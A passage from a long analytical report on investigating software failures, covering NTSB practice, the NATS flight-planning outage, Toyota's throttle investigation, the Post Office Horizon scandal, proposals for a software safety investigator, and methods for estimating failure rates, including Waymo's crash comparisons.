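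The audit measured use of the database, not its effect on missions. Even a rarely used database could justify its cost if one lesson saved a spacecraft. But completing a recommended action is weak evidence of improvement. With the email service, NASA did what GAO had asked, and many managers still did not use the database.

### Where AI tools could help

Language models could save engineers some of the time they say they lack. *Learning From Software Failures* cites early research on using them to turn incident data into reports, and suggests a chatbot that could advise engineers based on their organisation's past failures. After the Cloudflare outage, a language model could have assembled a timeline from logs and chat messages, but it could have recovered the programmer's reasons for writing the code only if someone had recorded them. A polished draft might make a postmortem worse if engineers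 approved it without discussing what was missing.

AI may be more useful for applying lessons than for writing them up. Cloudflare now turns lessons from its incidents into written coding rules. One rule allows the command that crashed its software in November only in tests and build scripts. An AI reviewer checks code against the rules and sends possible violations to a person. This gives programmers the relevant lesson without the searching that NASA's managers had to do. Cloudflare's announcement does not give the number of faults the reviewer has caught or missed, or how often it flags harmless code. Without those figures, other companies can't tell how much the method would help them.

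## Independent investigations and their recommendations

In an independent investigation, a body that neither built nor operated the failed system decides what to examine and publish, whereas a company writing its own postmortem decides this itself. Transport has permanent bodies for independent investigations, but most software failures get one only if a regulator, a minister or a court arranges it.

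### How a permanent investigator works

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and major accidents on railways, roads, ships and pipelines. It was part of the Department of Transportation until Congress separated the two in 1974, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. The department writes and enforces safety rules, so an accident may expose the department's own mistakes.

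Federal law lets NTSB investigators enter property, examine wreckage and demand documents and testimony. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), the agency also controls access to wreckage and records, and people who break its rules can face civil penalties.

According to the NTSB's *The Party System*, the agency has about 400 employees for roughly 2,500 accidents and incidents a year, so it brings in outside experts by making their organisations "parties" to an investigation. The aviation regulator, the FAA, is automatically a party when an aircraft is involved. The NTSB chooses the others, usually including the airline and the manufacturer. Parties help to gather facts, but the NTSB alone analyses them, determines the probable cause and issues recommendations.

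A manufacturer knows its product best but may also have the most to lose. RAND warned in a 2000 study that companies facing large lawsuits had reason to protect themselves during an investigation. Several rules limit this danger. The Code of Federal Regulations bars anyone who represents claimants or insurers from representing a party to the investigation, and courts cannot admit the NTSB's conclusions about cause in a lawsuit for damages. Employees can therefore explain a mistake with less fear that the final report will be used against their company, although lawyers can still question them separately.

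In January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew off a Boeing 737-9 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The NTSB found that four bolts had been missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft. Workers had opened the panel during manufacture without making the required record. After 17 months of work, the NTSB blamed Boeing's training, guidance and oversight, criticised the FAA's enforcement, and issued 19 new recommendations. Its investigators never heard the cockpit voice recording because later sound had overwritten it. Even with legal powers, investigators cannot recover a record that nobody made or kept, and they would have the same problem with a program that doesn't log its inputs.

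### How often anyone follows the recommendations

Within 90 days of receiving an NTSB recommendation, the Department of Transportation must say whether it will adopt it. The department may refuse, and private companies don't have to reply. NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* explains that the agency tracks each recommendation until it closes the case, usually after several years.

Recipients have carried out 82 percent of the more than 13,000 recommendations that the NTSB has closed. In 2025 it closed 113 as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable, an acceptance rate of about 90 percent. The agency's website lists 67 and 9 for the same year, with no explanation for the difference, but the rate is similar.

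The 82 percent figure excludes open recommendations. At the end of 2025, federal transport agencies and the Coast Guard had given unacceptable responses to 197 open recommendations. Counting all 197 as refusals would lower the rate only to about 81 percent. The FAA's record is worse than average. In 2025 the NTSB closed nine recommendations to the FAA as acceptable and six as unacceptable, and 60 more remained open with an unacceptable response. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* found that nearly a quarter of the NTSB's recommendations to the FAA since 2000 had been either closed as unacceptable or replaced after another crash.

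Urgency seems to help get recommendations acted on. After an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the NTSB issued urgent recommendations within six weeks on separating helicopters from aeroplanes, and the transportation secretary acted on them immediately. The final report, a year after the crash, made 50 recommendations. Six months after that report, the agency's chairwoman was still pressing for action, insisting in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* (Homendy, 2026) that all 50 were necessary.

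The acceptance rate measures compliance with the NTSB's recommendations, not their effect on safety. The NTSB acknowledges that its full effect is hard to quantify, because success means accidents that did not happen. But it publishes the status of every recommendation, so outsiders can see who refused. Readers of a company's postmortem can seldom check whether its recommendations were followed.

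### Britain's air traffic failure of August 2023

On 28 August 2023, a public holiday, the system that processes flight plans for British air traffic controllers shut down. NATS, the company that runs it, had to process plans by hand, which cut its capacity from about 800 an hour to about 60. The failure affected more than 700,000 people and probably cost £75 million to £100 million. The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), which regulates NATS, appointed an independent panel of four, whose findings appear in the CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024).

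A valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris triggered the failure. A European system had added waypoints, the named positions that mark a route. NATS's software searched for the point where the flight would leave British airspace, accepting only waypoints that were also in the airline's original plan. It rejected two candidates and reached DVL, the code for Deauville in France. The original plan also contained DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software therefore calculated that the aircraft would leave British airspace before entering it, treated the data as corrupt and shut itself down. The backup ran the same software, received the same plan and also shut down, and the whole sequence took about 20 seconds.

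Engineers needed almost six hours to restore automatic processing. Whenever they reconnected the system, a message queue sent it the same flight plan and it shut down again. The specialist on call took an hour and a half to reach the site. NATS waited more than four hours before calling the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, which estimated that it found the solution within 30 minutes.

NATS had asked in its design document for software that could handle duplicate waypoint names, but the programmers left out the necessary logic, and testing did not reveal the omission. Both companies argued that nobody could reasonably have foreseen the exact combination of circumstances, and NATS noted that the system had processed more than 15 million plans without encountering it. But by the zero-failure bound, 15 million successes show with 99 percent confidence only that fewer than one plan in about 3.3 million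 causes a failure. The system had processed an average of about 3 million plans a year over about five years, so its record was consistent with a failure rate of about one a year.

Some of those 15 million plans had also gone through an earlier version of the software. In June 2024, after the panel had finished its report, NATS tested the original 2018 version and found that it would have set the plan aside for a person to handle and kept running. Frequentis Comsoft had left out the check that did this when it rewrote much of the software in 2021. NATS had not known that the check existed, and the CAA had audited neither version. The panel had to publish this in an addendum. An investigator with its own software laboratory might have run the test sooner.

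The panel also depended on voluntary cooperation. It wanted to survey affected passengers, but airlines declined to help, some citing data protection. It therefore relied on a smaller set of interviews and could not estimate the total harm to passengers.

The investigation made 34 recommendations. It recommended that NATS review how it checks suppliers' software, when backups should run different software, and when specialist engineers should be on site. It also recommended that the CAA strengthen its own oversight and that the government change the law. The CAA's *Addendum* (2026) reports that all 34 are complete or "embedded" in continuing policies and practices.

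"Embedded" can mean that nothing has changed yet. The CAA's *Recommendations from the Independent Review of NERL's August 2023 Flight Planning System* (2025) classes two proposed laws on passengers' rights as "embedded" because the government still intended to pursue them. Stronger financial incentives for NATS are also "embedded", although the CAA will not decide on them until 2028. Even "complete" sometimes means only that there is a plan, since the CAA closed the recommendation on checking software after NATS had agreed a list of actions and a timetable. The count of 34 out of 34 is therefore not comparable with the NTSB's 82 percent. There is some evidence of practical improvement, as the CAA credits NATS's response to another failure, on 30 July 2025, with preventing a repeat of the 2023 disruption.

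### What NASA could examine at Toyota

Starting in 2009, Toyota recalled millions of cars because floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal or the pedal could stick. Some drivers reported sudden acceleration that neither problem seemed to explain. The suspected cause was the electronic throttle, in which software controls the engine's air supply based on the pedal's position. NHTSA asked NASA to investigate.

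NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011) describes "unrestricted access" to the design, the source code and Toyota's engineers. But the software appendix, NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation*, reports that the software team had only four months and concentrated on one version of the 2005 Camry. The team worked in offices Toyota controlled, on computers Toyota supplied, and agreed not to take the code away. Other experts therefore could not easily repeat the work, though these conditions don't suggest obstruction, since Toyota flew in experts and answered more than 100 requests.

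NASA identified two ways in which the electronics could, in theory, open the throttle without recording an error. Two electrical faults could together imitate a pressed pedal, or the main processor's software could malfunction without the monitoring system detecting it. One pedal from a complainant's car contained a partial short circuit, caused by a tin whisker, which could have been the first of the two electrical faults. But warranty records and tests on six complainants' cars showed no sign that the full sequence was happening on the road. NASA also found no path to sudden acceleration in more than 280,000 lines of code.

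The investigators also lacked good records of the events themselves. Drivers reported about one case of sudden acceleration per 100,000 vehicles each year, and complaints rose after publicity. The 2005 Camry's crash recorder stored no data from before a crash, so it could not show which pedal a driver had been pressing.

NASA concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of large throttle openings, but added that the lack of proof "does not mean it could not occur". IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control System* quotes Ray LaHood, the transportation secretary, as saying less cautiously that there was "no electronic-based cause" for high-speed unintended acceleration in Toyotas. The US Department of Transportation said that NHTSA was still considering new rules, including one on brakes. A brake that overrides the throttle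 would help whether the cause was software, a floor mat or the driver's foot.

Critics objected to the process as well as the conclusion. Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a consultancy whose clients included lawyers suing Toyota, complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to find out how the agency and NASA had reached their conclusions.

In October 2013 an Oklahoma jury found Toyota liable for a 2007 crash that killed one woman and injured another. Two software experts, Michael Barr and Philip Koopman, testified for the plaintiffs. Koopman (2014) argues that NASA had too little time and information, and that it did not analyse the software in the chip that monitored the main processor. This omission is serious because one of NASA's two scenarios depended on the monitor missing an error.

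Barr examined more of the code than NASA had. Safety Research & Strategies (2013) reports that he found 81,514 violations of an industry set of coding rules, against NASA's 7,134. But NASA had checked only 35 of the rules and only part of the code, and a violation is not necessarily a fault. In *More on Bookout-Schwarz/Toyota* (2013), a mailing-list discussion among safety specialists, one participant suggested that the trial had revealed plausible ways for software to cause unintended acceleration but nothing that directly linked them to the crash. That seems a fair reading, though the trial did show that NASA's study was incomplete. Toyota settled before the jury could award punitive damages, and Barr's detailed report stayed confidential.

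### The Post Office's known errors

The Post Office scandal in Britain involved far better records of software faults, but the people who needed those records could not see them. From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office usually demanded it from the sub-postmaster, the self-employed person running the branch. By 2015 courts had convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data. The Post Office itself had brought most of the prosecutions.

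Fujitsu's support staff kept a Known Error Log, which described faults and how to deal with them, along with records of individual problems. Defendants rarely knew they existed. Seema Misra, a sub-postmaster in Surrey, went to prison in 2010 while pregnant. Shortly before her trial, Post Office and Fujitsu staff discussed a bug that had corrupted the accounts of about 60 branches, but the jury did not hear about it. The bug was in a newer version of Horizon than her branch had used, so it did not explain her losses, but it was directly relevant to the claim that the system was reliable.

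The law made the missing records more damaging. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales had to show that a computer was working properly before they could use its records as evidence. Parliament repealed this rule on the advice of the Law Commission, which considered it impractical. Courts then presumed that a computer was working unless there was evidence to the contrary. To challenge the presumption, a sub-postmaster needed evidence of faults, and most of that evidence belonged to Fujitsu.

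An independent review nearly exposed the problem. In 2012 the Post Office hired the forensic accountants Second Sight, who reported the next year that two bugs had affected 76 branches. They complained that the Post Office was withholding documents, and it ended their contract in 2015. Hundreds of sub-postmasters then sued, and court-ordered disclosure revealed the error log. In December 2019 the High Court ruled that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that bugs had caused false shortfalls.

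The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by law in May 2024. A public inquiry, which gained the power to compel evidence in 2021, published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. It covers the harm to sub-postmasters and their compensation, and links the scandal to as many as 13 suicides. The inquiry left the causes and responsibility to a later part of the report.

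Reform of the legal presumption has been slower. The Ministry of Justice asked for views in January 2025 and suggested treating software-generated records, such as Horizon's accounts, differently from ordinary digital evidence such as text messages. This distinction is sensible, because making prosecutors prove that every phone is reliable would be as impractical as the old rule. For systems like Horizon, requiring prosecutors to disclose known errors would probably help more than a general assurance that the computer was working.

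### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States briefly had something closer to an NTSB for computer security. President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security set it up in February 2022. Its part-time members were government officials and experts from private companies. The first of its three reports, in 2022, concerned a security hole in Log4j, a free program that many other products use to keep logs. The second, in 2023, examined a group of hackers called Lapsus$.

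The board's third report, in 2024, showed what an outside body could add to a company's own account. Hackers linked to China had used a stolen Microsoft key to read the email of senior US officials. The board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. Microsoft had published a probable explanation of how the hackers got the key, although it had no evidence that this had happened, and corrected it only after the board had asked about it repeatedly. The board could not establish how they got the key either.

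The board had no power to compel evidence, so it depended on companies to cooperate. The department asked Congress for a limited version of this power in 2023, but Congress did not grant it. The board also did not review the SolarWinds attack of 2020, although Biden's order had named it as the first subject. Some of the private members worked for competitors or customers of the companies under review. The NTSB's parties raise a similar problem, but they only help to collect facts, whereas the board's private members helped to write its conclusions.

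In January 2025 the new administration dismissed the board's members along with those of the department's other advisory committees. This stopped a review of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against US telecoms companies. The department named no replacements at the time. Other governments have adopted parts of the idea. Australia's 2024 Cyber Security Act created a review board that can demand documents from organisations involved in an incident, and EU law now lets the European Commission ask ENISA to review major incidents. The US, Australian and EU systems all concentrate on cyberattacks, so an accidental failure like NATS's would probably fall outside them.

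### Whether software needs a standing investigator

In 2016 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board, modelled partly on the NTSB. The main argument for such a body is that it could have legal powers to obtain evidence. Second Sight lost its access when its client ended the contract, while the High Court could order disclosure. AI companies have so far given outsiders access on terms similar to Second Sight's. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI allowed three researchers to work on its premises over six days and could redact what they published. An investigator with legal powers could also order a company to preserve the exact model, settings and logs before it replaced them.

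A permanent body would keep its staff and methods from one case to the next, whereas the NATS panel started from nothing and disbanded when it finished. A permanent body could also ask the same questions each time, so its reports could be compared, and could notice when a second company had ignored the lesson of the first company's failure.

The number of failures is the most obvious obstacle. EU financial firms alone reported more major incidents in 2025 than the NTSB investigates in a year across all forms of transport. But NTSB board members voted on only 18 of the 1,436 reports the agency adopted in 2025, and staff issued the rest under delegated authority. A software investigator could be much more selective, taking perhaps a dozen failures a year that killed people, disrupted essential services or involved a component that many other organisations use.

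The NTSB's budget is roughly $140 million a year, not far above the cost of the 2023 air traffic failure. A smaller body could pay for itself by preventing one such failure every few years, but no one has shown that it would.

Deciding what the body would cover is more difficult. The NTSB already investigates software in vehicles, as it did after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Medical and financial regulators know their industries better than a general software agency could. A new body might duplicate these agencies' work and compete with them for the same scarce experts. Giving existing investigators more software engineers would avoid this, but it would leave out systems like Horizon, whose industry had no accident investigator.

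Independent investigations may also make companies less candid. Cloudflare chooses to publish unusually frank postmortems, and its lawyers might object if a government body could use them to open an inquiry. A rule like the NTSB's, which bars the use of its conclusions in lawsuits, could partly address this concern. The investigator would still have to withhold some details of trade secrets and unpatched security holes, like the regulators who collect failure reports.

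An AI company may replace a model several times in the 17 months the NTSB took to investigate the Boeing panel, so findings about one model's behaviour could be out of date by the time they are published. Investigators could publish those findings in an early factual report, much as the NTSB issued urgent recommendations after the Washington collision. Findings about how the company tested the model, who could stop it and which warnings staff ignored would stay relevant for longer, and most of the NTSB's findings about Boeing were of this kind.

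On balance, there is a good case for a small investigator with the power to preserve and demand evidence, limited to serious failures that no existing body covers. The case for a large agency is weaker, because existing examples show that investigations can find causes but do not show how many failures they prevent. Recipients of the investigator's recommendations should have to respond publicly by a deadline, and the investigator, not the recipient, should decide when each recommendation is complete. The investigator should record a recommendation as unfinished if it has led only to a promised law or an agreed timetable.

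## Turning failure reports into failure rates

Suppose customers report 40 failures of product A, which ran for 80 million hours, and 10 failures of product B, which ran for 5 million hours. A had 0.5 reported failures per million hours and B had 2, so B's rate was four times higher even though it had fewer reported failures.

The gap widens if B's customers report less. If customers report 80 percent of A's failures and 20 percent of B's, each product really failed about 50 times. The estimates become 0.625 failures per million hours for A and 10 for B, so B fails 16 times as often. In general:

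estimated failure rate = reported failures / (fraction reported × exposure)

Comparing two products therefore requires three numbers for each: the number of reported failures, the exposure and the fraction of failures reported. The last is usually the hardest to find, but checking the reports against a separate list of failures can give an estimate. If technicians kept their own log of 25 failures of B and customers had reported five of them, that suggests customers report about 20 percent. The method assumes that the failures in the log are typical, but serious failures tend to reach both lists, which makes reporting look more complete than it is.

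Collecting more reports would reduce the error due to chance, but not the error from assuming the wrong reporting fraction. With only ten reports, chance alone could put B's reported rate anywhere between about 1 and 3.7 per million hours. But if customers reported 5 percent of failures instead of the assumed 20 percent, the estimate of 10 per million hours should be 40, and it would stay too low by a factor of four however many reports came in.

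### Attempts to count software failures

Sociologist Donald MacKenzie's *Computer-related accidental death* (1994) estimates, mainly from published accounts, that accidents involving computers killed about 1,100 people worldwide up to the end of 1992, give or take 1,000. More than 90 percent of these deaths involved the way people and computers interacted. Software errors accounted for about 3 percent, and most of those deaths came from one event in 1991, when a Patriot battery failed to intercept a missile that killed 28 American soldiers.

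MacKenzie's total depends heavily on how he defined each word of "computer-related accidental death". If a crew enters the wrong coordinates and flies into a mountain, one researcher might blame the crew and another the computer that accepted the coordinates. The main bias is that a death is counted only if someone suspected the computer and published the suspicion. The ILO (2011), the United Nations' labour agency, notes in its safety encyclopaedia that computer failures become public only when they are of general interest. MacKenzie's count also has no measure of exposure.

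Outages of large internet services are easier to notice. *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?* (Gunawi, Hao and colleagues, 2016) used 1,247 news stories and public postmortems to study 597 unplanned outages at 32 popular services from 2009 to 2015. That is at least 2.7 outages per service per year. These services are meant to run all the time, so calendar time is a reasonable measure of exposure, though it ignores how many people were using a service when it failed. The sample is biased toward famous services and operators that are open about their failures, so it could miss a week-long outage at a small payroll provider.

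*Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) is a newer open collection of data on the availability of web, cloud and gaming services. Availability is the share of time a service works, so it already has calendar time as its denominator. According to the paper's introduction, cloud services, unlike cars, have no standard evaluation of their reliability.

The Verica Open Incident Database (VOID) collects incident reports that companies have made public. Verica, the software company that started it, announced nearly 10,000 incidents from just under 600 companies in the second annual report, and the VOID (2024) later put the total at over 10,000. According to its founder, Nash (2022), the database also records what kind of analysis a company carried out, if the company mentions it. These reports are useful for studying how companies explain failures. But a company that posts every five-minute interruption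 will have far more entries than one that posts nothing, so ranking companies by number of incidents would partly measure how openly they report them.

*FAIL*, which uses language models to build a database from the news, searched 11 news outlets for 13 phrases such as "software bug" and collected 137,427 articles. A language model discarded articles that were irrelevant or lacked detail, and software then grouped the rest by event. This left 2,457 failures, described in 4,184 articles. In a test on failures that the researchers had analysed by hand, the system extracted 90 percent of the facts. It saves a lot of labour, since an earlier study of 3,977 software problems in the news took people about 1,000 hours.

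Even so, *FAIL* found fewer failures in 13 years than EU financial firms reported as major incidents in 2025 alone. The totals aren't directly comparable, since one failure can produce dozens of reports from banks, but the contrast gives some idea of how much the news leaves out. *FAIL* also found that the consequences of software failures had become more severe over the decade. That may be true, but the same trend would appear if news coverage of minor bugs had declined.

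### Testing news counts against compulsory reports

California offers a rare chance to measure this bias, because companies that test self-driving cars there must report their collisions and the miles they drive. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared those collision reports with the self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database, which relies mostly on the news. From 2019 to early 2025, the database recorded at most four incidents a month, while the state received up to 22 collision reports. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.12, where 0 means they were unrelated and 1 means they rose and fell together. Allowing for delays in news coverage raised it only to 0.2, which could easily be due to chance.

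Someone who followed the news would therefore have learned almost nothing about whether reported collisions were rising or falling. The comparison is imperfect because the database also covers incidents outside California, but most of the driverless testing took place in California.

Abraham and colleagues also divided the number of incidents reported in the news by the miles driven in California. From December 2020 to November 2024, the monthly count stayed flat while the rate per million miles declined. They attribute the number of incidents to more driving rather than worse driving. The data are consistent with that explanation but provide little support for it, because a trend of that size would appear about 27 percent of the time even if the rate had not changed.

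Nobody knows how many people make deepfakes, which are fake images, audio or video made with AI. Abraham and colleagues used the popularity of eight deepfake programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, as a substitute for exposure. This is better than ignoring growth, but a tool's popularity among programmers may be only weakly related to how often fraudsters use it.

### Why average repair time is a poor measure

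A company knows about far more of its own failures than outsiders do, but it can still measure them badly. Many companies track mean time to recovery (MTTR), the average time from the start of an incident until service returns. *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a report by Davidovič for Google, tested whether MTTR could reveal an improvement that was known to have happened.

Davidovič ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a random experiment many times to see how often each result occurs. The simulation used real incident durations from three companies, which had 173, 103 and 609 incidents in 2019. Each run drew two random groups of incidents from one company's record, shortened every incident in the second group by 10 percent to represent a tool that always worked, and compared the two groups' average durations.

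*Measuring Changes in Breach Rates* (Benninghoff, 2024) quotes results in which the average got worse in 38 percent of the simulations for the first company, 40 percent for the second and 20 percent for the third. Judging by the average, a manager at either of the first two companies would have had about a 40 percent chance of concluding that a useful tool had done harm.

The average length of an incident depends mostly on a few very long ones. Suppose a company has nine incidents of 30 minutes and one of 20 hours. The average is 147 minutes. The next year, repairs take 10 percent less time, but the company happens to have two of the long incidents and eight of the short ones. The average rises to 238 minutes.

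The average also depends on which incidents staff report. If staff in the first year had also logged ten trivial incidents of five minutes each, the average would have been 76 minutes instead of 147, with no change in the service. In *Incident Management Metrics That Matter*, de Vesine and Luck warn that repair times and raw incident counts both create perverse incentives. Here, the easiest way to lower the average is to declare more small incidents.

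Benninghoff has the same doubts about counting security breaches, and a short calculation shows why. If a company averages 103 incidents a year and cuts its true rate by 10 percent, it should expect about 93 the next year. The difference between the two counts has a standard deviation of about 14, the square root of 103 + 93. Even if incidents are independent and use stays constant, the count would therefore rise nearly one time in four despite the improvement. A much larger improvement, such as halving the failures, would almost certainly be noticeable.

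### Waymo's crashes per mile

Boiler insurers counted their inspections as well as the defects they found, and Waymo publishes its miles as well as its crashes. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo's *Safety Impact* compares the company's crash rates with those of human drivers in the same places. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reported these comparison figures, which Waymo released in September.

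| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The rates cover every crash in which a Waymo car hit something or was hit, whoever was at fault. For human drivers, Waymo's researchers start with police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. They keep only passenger vehicles on the types of road Waymo uses, which excludes freeways. They then make three adjustments.

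One step in comparing Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers is to count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Waymo's mileage covers only its own car in a collision, so the comparable human rate is one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Counting crashes would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are, since an average crash involves 1.8 vehicles.

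The researchers also adjust for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so the researchers divide the police figure by 0.68. This is the formula from the beginning of the section, with an estimate in place of the unknown fraction. They don't adjust the figures for airbag or serious-injury crashes, because they have no good estimate for airbag crashes. Leaving those figures unadjusted probably favours the human drivers.

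The last adjustment is for location. Suppose human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown. Their overall rate is 3. A taxi fleet that does three-quarters of its driving downtown should be compared with a rate of 5, because:

0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2 = 5

A fleet with 4 crashes per million miles would look worse than human drivers if it were compared with the unadjusted figure of 3, even though it was actually better.

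### Objections to the comparison

Waymo chose the methods and has an interest in the result, so an outside study is more reassuring, even though Waymo has published its data and had its methods peer reviewed. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, reports one in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers examined crash reports from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Only 22 percent of 736 crashes qualified. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68 percent fewer of these crashes and 81 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

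The IIHS results varied more by city. Waymo's rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco, and in Austin, where it had driven little, it was 4 percent higher. Waymo reported an injury crash rate in San Francisco 90 percent below the human rate. The two studies count different crashes over different periods, and Waymo's adjustment for location may explain part of the gap. Both found a similar overall drop in injury crashes. But IIHS also had to use Waymo's mileage figures, so its study doesn't verify them.

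The correction for unreported injuries has little effect on the comparison, though it is another possible source of error because it is a national estimate and cities may differ. Without it, the human rate for injury crashes would be 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74 percent lower.

Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, calculates from state data that Waymo's cars drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger. An empty car has fewer people to injure, so Waymo could have fewer injuries without driving any better. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, including pedestrians and people in other cars, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Crashes that deploy an airbag are down 82 percent, the same as crashes that injure someone, which suggests that empty cars explain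 only a small part of the drop in injuries.

The human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and people driving old cars, so it is easier to beat than a careful driver in a new car. Waymo answers that it is measuring its effect on current traffic, and that nobody records how many miles sober drivers travel. Insurance claims give a partial answer. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90 percent fewer than drivers of recent models. The newer cars made surprisingly little difference, though Waymo also took part in that study.

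The figure for serious injuries is the least certain of the three. A 95 percent reduction with 55 crashes avoided implies that Waymo had about three such crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Waymo could have had only three by chance when the expected number was as high as nine, which would still be 85 percent fewer. Waymo also leaves a crash out of this category until it obtains a police report confirming the injury. Three late reports would lower the reduction to 90 percent. Waymo has not driven far enough to publish a separate comparison for deaths.

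The totals combine many versions of the software, so they can't show that the latest version is as safe as earlier ones. Waymo reasonably defends averaging across versions by pointing out that splitting the miles by version would leave too few crashes to analyse, and that studies of emergency braking also combine different manufacturers' systems.

On the surface streets where it operates, Waymo's fleet has injured people much less often per mile than human drivers have, and none of these objections comes close to reversing that result. The evidence doesn't cover freeways, snow or other companies.

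Other companies must report crashes but not miles, so IIHS could not calculate a rate from the 50 Cruise crashes and ten Zoox crashes it judged serious enough for an ordinary driver to report. Researchers can still compare the types of crash. If a fleet reduces one type more than the rest, that type becomes a smaller share of its crashes, and researchers can measure that share without mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) uses this approach for every company that reports driverless crashes and finds differences in the same direction as Waymo's. In Waymo's own data, rear-end collisions make up about half of injury crashes, against about a sixth for human drivers, because injuries at intersections fell much further. The method can't show whether a fleet crashes more or less overall.

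Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that the company that runs an AI system usually has the best record of its use, and it also has the most to gain from a favourable result. They don't think this makes the company's analysis invalid, but they want the company to disclose its definitions and methods, and outsiders to repeat the work where possible.

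### Telling a real fall from a change in reporting

A reported failure rate is the true rate multiplied by the fraction of failures reported, so it halves if either halves. Suppose customers report ten failures of product B over 5 million hours of use, then five over the next 5 million. B may be failing half as often, or its customers may be half as likely to report a failure.

A change in reporting rules can lower the number of crash reports even if the cars drive exactly as before. Until NHTSA changed its crash order in 2025, for example, companies had to report a crash when a driverless car scraped its underside entering a car park. To compare the periods before and after the change, an analyst can apply the narrower definition to both, or count only outcomes that companies had to report throughout, such as injuries and airbag deployments.

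Reporting delays can also make failure rates seem to fall when they haven't. The self-driving incidents that Abraham and colleagues studied reached the database an average of 170 days after they happened, so the most recent months will nearly always look safer than they were. To compare two years fairly, an analyst could count only the failures in each year that were reported within 90 days of happening. This discards some data but gives both years the same reporting window.

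Publicity increases reporting, as it did when complaints about Toyota's cars rose after news coverage. Abraham and colleagues tried to correct for attention to deepfakes using the number of Google searches for the word. But people also search more when there are more deepfakes, so this correction could remove part of a real increase.

Severe failures are harder to overlook than minor ones, so the ratio between them can help distinguish a drop in failures from a drop in reporting. If reports of minor failures fall from 200 to 100 while reports of severe ones stay at 20, people have probably become less willing to report small problems. If both fall by half, a real improvement is more likely. A change in the ratio is not conclusive, since engineers might have fixed only the faults that cause minor failures, but it is a reason to check whether reporting has changed.

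The best check is a second source that the change in reporting could not have affected, such as insurance claims or automatic crash logs. For product B, that source could be the technicians' log. Suppose it lists 20 failures in the new period. If customers reported two of them, the fraction reported has dropped from 20 percent to 10, and the estimated failure rate is still 10 per million hours. If customers reported four, the fraction is unchanged and the estimated rate has fallen to 5. With only 20 failures in the log, though, the difference between two and four could easily be chance. Distinguishing the two explanations with reasonable confidence would take a log of about 200 failures in each period.

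## Testing a software standard against outcomes

Few researchers have tested a software standard by comparing the failure rates of products that followed it with those of similar products that did not. In 2014 two NASA researchers, Graydon and Holloway, held a workshop with companies, regulators and academics on how to run more of these tests. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, which describes the ideas from the workshop, they point out that people often accept software because it conforms to a standard, such as DO-178C for aircraft or IEC 61508 for industrial control, although there is little good evidence that these standards work.

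### What it means for a standard to work

Researchers first have to decide what a standard should achieve. DO-178C mostly concerns whether a program does what its requirements specify, and leaves the safety analysis behind those requirements to other standards. It therefore does not rule out dangerous requirements like those behind the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, does cover safety analysis, but only of the electronic systems a carmaker has chosen to include. It would apply to electronic stability control, for example, but not to the decision whether to fit it, which might matter more for safety.

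Graydon and Holloway describe four things people may mean when they say that a standard works. The most ambitious is that conformance limits the remaining doubt about a product enough for a regulator to rely on it. A more modest claim is that the standard prevents particular mistakes that have caused trouble before. This is easier to test but may not carry over to new technology. A rule against jumping backward in a program might have reduced errors in assembly language, but it doesn't apply to most modern languages. A standard might also work by teaching developers good habits or by keeping incompetent ones out of the market. Or it might give assessors leverage by letting them refuse to certify a product until the developer makes it safer.

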